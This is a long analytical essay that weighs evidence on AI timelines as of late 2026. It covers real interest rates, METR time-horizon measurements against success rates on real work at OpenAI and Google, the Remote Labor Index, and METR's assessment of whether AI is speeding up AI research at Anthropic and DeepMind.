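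Forecasters also act on their beliefs through their careers and investments. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, says in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars and building organizations because they believe a new industrial revolution is close. He contrasts this with financial markets, which don't seem to predict one with much confidence.

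### What interest rates imply

Halperin's comparison comes from an argument he made with Chow and Mazlish in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the argument and defines transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

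People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in ten years, or if they expect to be dead. Fewer people then lend, so borrowers have to pay more. Suppose you thought humanity had a 50% chance of going extinct next year. If you borrowed $10 without interest, you would expect to repay only $5, so you would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%.

Economists write the relationship as r = ρ + σg. Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including their chance of dying), g is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mix of lean and rich years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

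Nobody is certain of 30% growth, so Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. The model gives these increases in the 30-year real interest rate, compared with a world in which transformative AI is impossible.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
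| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

Whether investors expect AI to bring prosperity or disaster makes little difference to the predicted rate. In the 45% case, raising the chance that AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% increases the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. This makes rates more useful than share prices, which could rise if investors expected prosperity but would be wiped out by extinction.

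The actual 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and the authors concluded that markets were decisively rejecting timelines of less than ten years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also used low rates as evidence for long timelines. One of them was a one-year real rate of 1.2%, which has little bearing on what investors expect to happen in 20 years.

According to Halperin, the 30-year rate had reached 2.75% by 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. That was still within the historical range and far below the rate the model gives for short timelines.

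The largest numbers in the table depend on the probability that transformative AI arrives late. The model assumes that the yearly chance of arrival stays the same for all 30 years. If the chance is 50% in every five-year period, there is less than a 2% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive within 30 years. In most real forecasts, that chance is much higher.

Money due in 30 years is worth almost nothing to a lender if transformative AI arrives early. The price of a 30-year bond therefore depends mainly on q, the chance that transformative AI does not arrive within those 30 years, and the interest rate rises by roughly ln(1/q)/30. If the chance of arrival is 50% every five years, the rise is 13.9 percentage points, close to the model's 13.0.

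Suppose that SAR would quickly lead to transformative AI, and that it will never come if it hasn't come by 2030. Ana's numbers would then raise the 30-year rate by about 6.3 points, Ben's by 2.7 and Carl's by 0.4. Any chance of a later arrival would add to these figures. The rate rose by 1.15 points between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Even if AI caused the whole rise, that would imply only about a 29% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. If the theory is right, investors are closer to Carl than to Ana or Ben.

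### Objections to the interest-rate argument

SAR and transformative AI are different milestones. An AI company could have a SAR in 2027 while the economy grows by 5% a year for the next decade. Halperin says that 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates, and that his argument only rules out extreme growth soon. His argument is therefore stronger evidence against a forecast of explosive economic growth by 2030 than against a forecast of only automated AI research.

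The reason rates have risen is also unclear. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes most of this year's increase to a strong economy, and much of that strength to the AI boom. Companies are borrowing and spending heavily on data centres, which raises interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth. The two-year yield rose by 1.17 percentage points and the 30-year yield by only 0.49, which looks more like a response to current spending than to a transformation lasting decades.

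Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. When AI shares fell sharply in early November over worries about tighter rules for data centres, long-term yields barely moved. He argues yields would have fallen if AI had been holding them up.

Studies of how bond markets respond to AI news are harder to reconcile with the theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. If news of AI progress makes investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should rise. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier.

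Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, used a different method and found a change in the same direction. They studied the natural real rate, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over all the three-day periods around AI news combined, their four estimates of the rate fell by between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government finances explained only about a fifth of the overall rise, so they call its cause a puzzle.

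These results are evidence against the idea that bond investors ignore AI, but they don't show what investors expect. In a simple model with one representative investor, Andrews and Farboodi's result would mean that a typical release made people expect slower consumption growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Either seems an odd reaction to good news about AI.

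The paper also discusses explanations in which investors differ. AI might enrich people who already save a lot, and they would then buy more bonds. It might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Either could lower yields even while investors expected faster growth.

Some economic models predict that advanced AI would lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper in which AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds instead that if people's share of AI labor depends on their wealth when AI arrives, one-year rates could rise to 10–16% beforehand, compared with about 3% otherwise.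 Because reasonable models disagree about the direction, low rates can't be strong evidence of long timelines.

Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality. They replied that rich investors have the most influence on asset prices, so their plans to spend or save would dominate even if only they gained from AI. They also argued that growth of 30% a year could hardly benefit just a few people. But their reply assumes that the people who gain from AI also set the price of safe bonds, which does not hold in some of the newer models.

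Their historical evidence is also limited. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth. But inflation-linked bonds, which give the cleanest measure of real rates, have existed for only a few decades, and no country came close to 30% growth in that time.

The markets could also be wrong. Chow and colleagues think investors are usually good at spotting what matters. They cite the economist Armen Alchian, who worked out from a 461% rise in lithium producers' shares that lithium was the material in the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954. But the bomb already existed when those investors bought shares, while a bond investor in 2026 has to judge a technology that nobody has built.

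Anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues report that Paul Christiano had written publicly about making such a bet. The bet could fail even if short timelines are correct, because AI might kill everyone before other investors noticed, or rates might fall first and force the bettor to close the position at a loss. Borrowing money to spend now avoids the first problem, since it doesn't depend on market prices changing.

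A fund of inflation-linked bonds that loses about 20% when rates rise by one point would have fallen roughly 23% in price as rates rose from 1.6% to 2.75%. Someone who had bet against the fund because of short AI timelines would have made money so far, before costs, even if deficits caused the whole increase in rates.

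## Whether success on timed test tasks carries over to real work

Interest rates reflect, at best, what investors expect of AI. Tests of AI systems are more direct evidence, and both AI Futures Project and Todd extrapolate from METR's time horizons. But a time horizon measures success on test tasks, and a company can replace its researchers only if AI succeeds at their actual work.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

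METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needed an hour and another needed four, the task would count as two hours long. The curve it then fits to a model's results is logistic, or S-shaped:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

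The curve is usually shallow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which makes β about 0.58. The same curve predicts that the model would complete about one in five 52-hour tasks.

A model can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

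The people that METR times are also new to the project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### The record since March 2025

| Published | Best model | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | 7 months, for 2019–2025 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.3 months since 2023, 2.9 months since 2024 |
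| November 2026 | best public model | 27 hours | 3.6 months |

The January figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, for which METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new and harder tasks.

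Changing the tasks can change the trend. METR calculated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with the old task collection and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The November figures may contain a similar effect in the other direction. Horizons grew about fivefold in the year between Claude Opus 4.5 and the 27-hour result, which is one doubling every five months. That comparison mixes two sets of tasks, so it doesn't refute the 3.6-month doubling time, but it is a reason to try a slower pace as well.

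Estimates of a model's time horizon are much less certain than estimates of how fast horizons are growing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for errors in the human completion times changed doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

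ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more capable people. If METR did, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and the true trend would be steeper.

The same percentage increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes growth look faster in trends that start in 2023, but it can't explain growth since March 2025.

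### Extending the trend

Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings (log₂(167/27)). At 3.6 months each, they take nine and a half months, counting from late November 2026. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings from the same 27 hours.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's latest) | September 2027 | October 2028 |
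| 5 months (since Claude Opus 4.5) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 7 months (2019–2025) | June 2028 | July 2030 |

If the 27 hours were 2.3 times too high or too low, the dates in the top row would move by a little over four months. A range as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 would spread each date over 13 months. The doubling time matters more than either, because it moves the date for the working year by 21 months.

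The pace could also change. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicted early in 2026 that growth would slow that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A 3.6-month doubling time is tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of the slowdown by November, but the prediction also covers 2027.

These dates don't show when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, because nobody knows which horizon an AC needs. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that it needs an 80% horizon of one year. Todd put the best 80% horizon at about three hours in September, so reaching a year at METR's latest pace would take until mid-2029. For an AC to arrive by Kokotajlo's date of November 2027, either growth would have to accelerate or a horizon shorter than a year would have to be enough.

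There may be no such threshold. METR's *MirrorCode* (2026) reported in April that AI agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines, but companies went on employing engineers. Rebuilding an existing program is unusually easy to specify and check, while an engineer's job includes a lot of work that is hard to specify and check.

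### Objections to the test

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He complains, among other things, that the tasks are unrealistic because software grades the answers, few tasks punish a single mistake, and nothing changes while the model is working. METR had itself listed these differences from real work and scored its tasks for "messiness". No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result.

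METR's later work supports the complaint. METR asked software project maintainers to review code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and according to its *Notes*, they would have rejected about half of it. If half of all passing work were unusable at every task length, a model could never produce usable work more than 50% of the time, so it would have no 80% time horizon. A time horizon for real work can grow only if models also get better at the things automatic tests miss.

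Witkin also objects that solutions to about a third of HCAST, the largest set of tasks in the original study, were public, so models may have memorized some of them. This could distort the measured trend as well as the level of ability, because newer models have had more chances to see the answers. The continued growth on METR's new tasks in November makes memorization less likely to be the main cause of the trend.

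He also criticizes METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. METR used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and recruited most of the people through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewards working slowly, though it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. These are good reasons to distrust any particular horizon. They matter less for the doubling time, because if everyone took twice as long as they should have, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

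The most serious of these complaints is that the tasks are unrealistic, since a model might improve quickly at tidy tasks and slowly at messy ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that time horizons grew at broadly similar rates on nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, though their lengths differed greatly. Because these were also benchmarks, the result may not carry over to real work.

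METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI tests, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, said he was not surprised. Designing tests is part of an AI researcher's job, so the models are weak in an ability that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would need. A single round of results can't show how fast that weakness is shrinking.

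### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Since September 2026, forecasters have been able to compare METR's results with data from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

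In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's summary with others from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

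| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looked finished could contain mistakes people had to put a lot of effort into correcting.

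In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data and a similar chart from Google to argue against time-horizon forecasts. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would predict 80% horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

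Naam's 16-minute figure includes an adjustment in OpenAI's favor, which raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI's headline figures are success rates for tasks of a given length rather than horizons, but they allow a rough check. Placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two points gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for October. The exact match is luck, since this calculation uses the unadjusted rates and extends the curve far beyond the data, but it does show that Naam's figure is plausible.

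The nine-minute figure is Naam's reading of a chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

Much of the 33-fold gap comes from the comparison Naam chose. The gap implies a horizon of nearly nine hours (33 times 16 minutes), which is an indirect estimate from an ECI score. METR's direct measurements of the 80% horizon are shorter. Todd's figure was three hours, and Naam's copy of METR's chart shows four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Those are 11 and 15 times as long as 16 minutes, though OpenAI's newest agents may be better than the models METR tested.

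Naam acknowledges that METR had already expected experts who know a field to finish some tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed. If OpenAI's estimates of task length refer to its own researchers, this difference in speed could by itself explain most of an 11- or 15-fold gap. Agents would then be doing no worse at OpenAI than on METR's tests, but the same task would count as shorter at OpenAI because its researchers finish it faster.

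### A gap in level and a gap in growth

If real-work horizons grow as fast as test horizons, even a large gap between them delays real-work capability only briefly. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, which take about two years at 3.6 months each. A forecaster who ignored the gap would therefore be about two years too early, which is a serious error in a forecast for 2027 but a minor one in a forecast for the 2040s.

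Slower growth on real work is a bigger problem. If test horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every seven, then after two years test horizons will have grown about 100-fold and real-work horizons only 11-fold. The ratio between them would be about nine times what it was at the start, and forecasts of real work based on the tests would get worse every year.

Naam believes this is happening. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short time to judge by, since the horizon would double only about once in that time on METR's trend. That period also includes the weeks after July's security incident, when OpenAI put new restrictions on its research systems that may have affected the agents' work.

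OpenAI's rates for March and October cover a longer period. Drawing the same kind of curve through each month's two points gives these horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

How well success on timed tests carries over to real work depends on how reliable the AI has to be. At a 35% success rate, real-work horizons grew almost as fast as METR's latest trend. At 50% they grew somewhat more slowly, and at 80% they hardly grew. On METR's tests, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If the difference is real, agents at OpenAI are completing some longer tasks but still failing at many short ones, which fits Karpathy's point about reliability.

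The bottom row is fragile, however. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and the doubling time would be six months instead of 19. Worse performance on long tasks would produce a better result, which suggests that the estimate depends too much on the curve. The same change barely affects the 50% row.

If we extend that row in the same way as METR's trend, starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubling every five months, agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in about May 2029 and on year-long tasks in late 2030. METR's trend gives September 2027 and October 2028. By this estimate, someone who treats test horizons as real-work horizons is about two years too early. The 2029 and 2030 dates fit Todd's forecast for around 2030 much better than AI Futures Project's for 2027, unless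 SAR needs much less than a month-long horizon or growth speeds up.

According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which could undermine this calculation. If employees now hand over harder problems, the success rates understate progress. But OpenAI also noted in its September report that the use of agents had increased greatly for monitoring training runs and for technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. If agents only monitored runs and wrote serving code, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of their tasks, their overall success would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the models. A similar shift within each group of task lengths could account for a good part of the apparent growth.

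### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real work outside AI companies, using projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

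This is evidence against the idea that AI is improving only on artificial tests. The index avoids one of Witkin's main objections because it compares finished work with a professional's instead of checking answers automatically. Progress on the index was also faster than at OpenAI. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 27-fold in about 13 months. At OpenAI they rose about threefold or fourfold in seven months, depending on task length, and at that pace they would rise seven- to elevenfold in 13 months.

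The index still has limits as a guide to automated research. A freelancer's client has usually already decided what to make, while choosing what to work on is a large part of a researcher's job. Freelancers also rarely need years of knowledge about one company's systems. And because the index gives a single percentage for projects of many sizes, it doesn't translate into a time horizon. A higher score could come from doing longer projects or from doing short ones more reliably.

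The 41.3% also depends on one new model. Anthropic's table gave about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It is fair to say that in 2026 the best agents went from failing at nearly every project to failing at somewhat more than half.

The same model did less well in another test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. The two results are compatible, because an employer who needs dependable work has little use for an assistant that matches a professional two times in five, unless checking the work takes much less effort than doing it.

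### A measurement that would settle the question

An AI company could find out within a year or so whether time horizons on real work are keeping up with those METR measures on its test tasks. It would draw a random sample of its researchers' tasks, including those they don't currently give to agents. Staff who know the systems would be timed doing some of the tasks, so that task lengths were measured rather than estimated by a classifier. Agents would attempt the same tasks without help. Researchers would then judge whether they could use each piece of work, without knowing if a person or an AI had done it.

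The company would need to repeat this every few months, running old and new models on the same tasks, to separate improvements in the models from changes in the mix of work. The sample should include plenty of tasks between five minutes and an hour, where success is near 80%, so that the company can measure the 80% horizon directly instead of extrapolating it. An outside evaluator such as METR could run the same procedure at several companies, which would show whether OpenAI is typical.

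Starting from the rough figures for October 2026, predictions for such a study vary widely with the assumed growth rate. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 2.2 hours to about 22 by October 2027. If it doubles every five months, it will reach about 12 hours, and if every seven months, about seven hours. The 80% horizon will be close to three hours at METR's pace, but under half an hour at the pace in the table. A company whose AI fails at one in five half-hour tasks would be very unlikely to dismiss its researchers before the end of 2027.

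## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The growth rates measured in 2026 could rise if AI helps with the research. Past trends would then understate future progress, and a 2027 date would be more plausible.

Suppose human-level AI is four years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025, which would put it in December 2030. If progress is now twice as fast and stays that way, human-level AI arrives in December 2028. If the pace instead keeps doubling every year from there, it arrives in March 2028.

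The cause of a speed-up matters as much as its size. A better training method may help a company only once, while AI's help should grow with each new model, unless the remaining discoveries become harder more quickly than AI gets better at making them. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discuss a model of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

### METR's study of Anthropic

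METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access, which Zvi describes in detail in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

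The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had previously reported a factor of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models Anthropic had not released.

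METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, which is a wider range than the confidence interval. AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate the improvement.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a judgment it calls very uncertain, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR is also confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but ruling out that explanation doesn't measure how much AI contributed.

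METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would block progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Staff said that AI mostly assists human researchers, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report of about 100 pages and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions,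 saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR's conclusions are more credible than a company's own account because METR is independent. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. But independence doesn't resolve ambiguous data, which researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret.

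### Twelvefold uplift and a twofold speed-up

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

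Even if the employees were right, the company's research could be only twice as fast, because AI could make people 12 times as fast at their part of a project without shortening the time they spend waiting for experiments.

| Share of project time that AI speeds up 12-fold | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 55% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 5.7 |

We would expect a 12-fold uplift to produce a twofold speed-up if slightly over half of a project's time had been human work. The same uplift would produce a much larger speed-up if AI could also shorten the experiments, perhaps by choosing better ones.

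Timing explains some of the difference too. The employees were describing the newest model in October, but the factor of 1.9 covers a whole year, and they had weaker models for most of it. Research done with October's model will also take time to show up in benchmark scores. So if the 12-fold figure is even roughly right, AECI should rise faster in 2027.

AI tools may also speed up work that isn't very valuable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. For example, someone who can now make six charts in the time one used to take may need only two of them.

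The same survey shows a slower trend than Anthropic's polls. Participants estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. That multiplier minus one therefore doubled about every seven months in the first year, but at the forecast rate it would take 20 months to double again. Daniel Kokotajlo assumed a doubling time of five months in his August forecast.

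In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of the company's staff for its sample size, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. After a later survey gave a fourfold productivity uplift, Redwood Research asked Anthropic, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it. The wording matters because "How much faster are you?" could refer to a coding task, a working day or a year's research.

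### Other explanations for the acceleration

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the rise. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Revenue has also grown faster each year, which leaves companies more to spend. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026.

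Steady growth in spending can explain fast progress, but an acceleration requires some input to have started growing faster. METR is confident that training compute did not, but other inputs that companies buy, such as experiments, staff and data, may have. If those inputs explain half of the acceleration instead of a fifth, AI's own contribution is a speed-up of about 1.45 times instead of 1.7.

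The two explanations also overlap, because a company that pays for ten times as many hours of AI agents' work is both spending more and getting more help from AI. A shortage of chips to run the agents could stop this help from growing even if the models keep improving.

METR also raises the possibility that progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. If the normal pace is a quarter higher than the measured baseline, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to 1.5. But progress across the industry was fast for most of that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as quickly after April 2024 as in the two years before. So if the baseline was too low, the reason is likely specific to Anthropic or to Anthropic's index.

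Epoch AI's finding also weakens the case that AI caused the new acceleration. An acceleration of about the same size in 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, when AI could do little research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures combined, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. A new training method can evidently double the pace of progress without AI speeding up research, and another new method may have contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

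The size of the acceleration also depends on where the data is split. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined Anthropic's figures up to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the split at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the split one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger factor depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came only two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about eight points higher.

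Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and their scores support a faster trend. Zvi thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that one unusually good model was a lucky jump and that progress will return to its old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The scores are good evidence that progress has accelerated, but they don't show why.

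### Google DeepMind's results

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. It called the risk of AI speeding up AI research low for now. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

DeepMind surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists, and tracked its models with an internal index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

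These results are weaker evidence against acceleration than the headline suggests. A 30% increase, the low end of what METR considers plausible for Anthropic, is hard to distinguish from noise in about half a year of data. Still, if Google's pace had doubled, the index should have risen by about 0.18 points a month. Either AI is helping Google's research less than Anthropic's, or the two indexes measure different things.

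Google may have automated less. AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need a person's input. The share that people hand entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If it keeps growing by the same factor every five months, it will reach 50% around the end of 2027.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement. The same month, chief executive Sundar Pichai told Big Technology that "we are pretty far from the end state", though agents were already helping researchers build models (*Far from RSI?*). In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further, saying that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the models' capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

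Pichai was talking about a fully automated loop, so his remark is compatible with the other two. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the October report, which attributed Argon's gains to investment and computing power. Google released several more models that autumn, and AI may have contributed more to those. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and Google has a reason to advertise self-improvement because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. The October figures are better evidence, even though they are slightly older.

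### Code and agent activity

Some of the most striking figures measure how much work AI does rather than how much the research advances. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled individual researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and concise as the old. He notes that others at METR disagree.

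In a common economic formula, research output grows by a factor equal to the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

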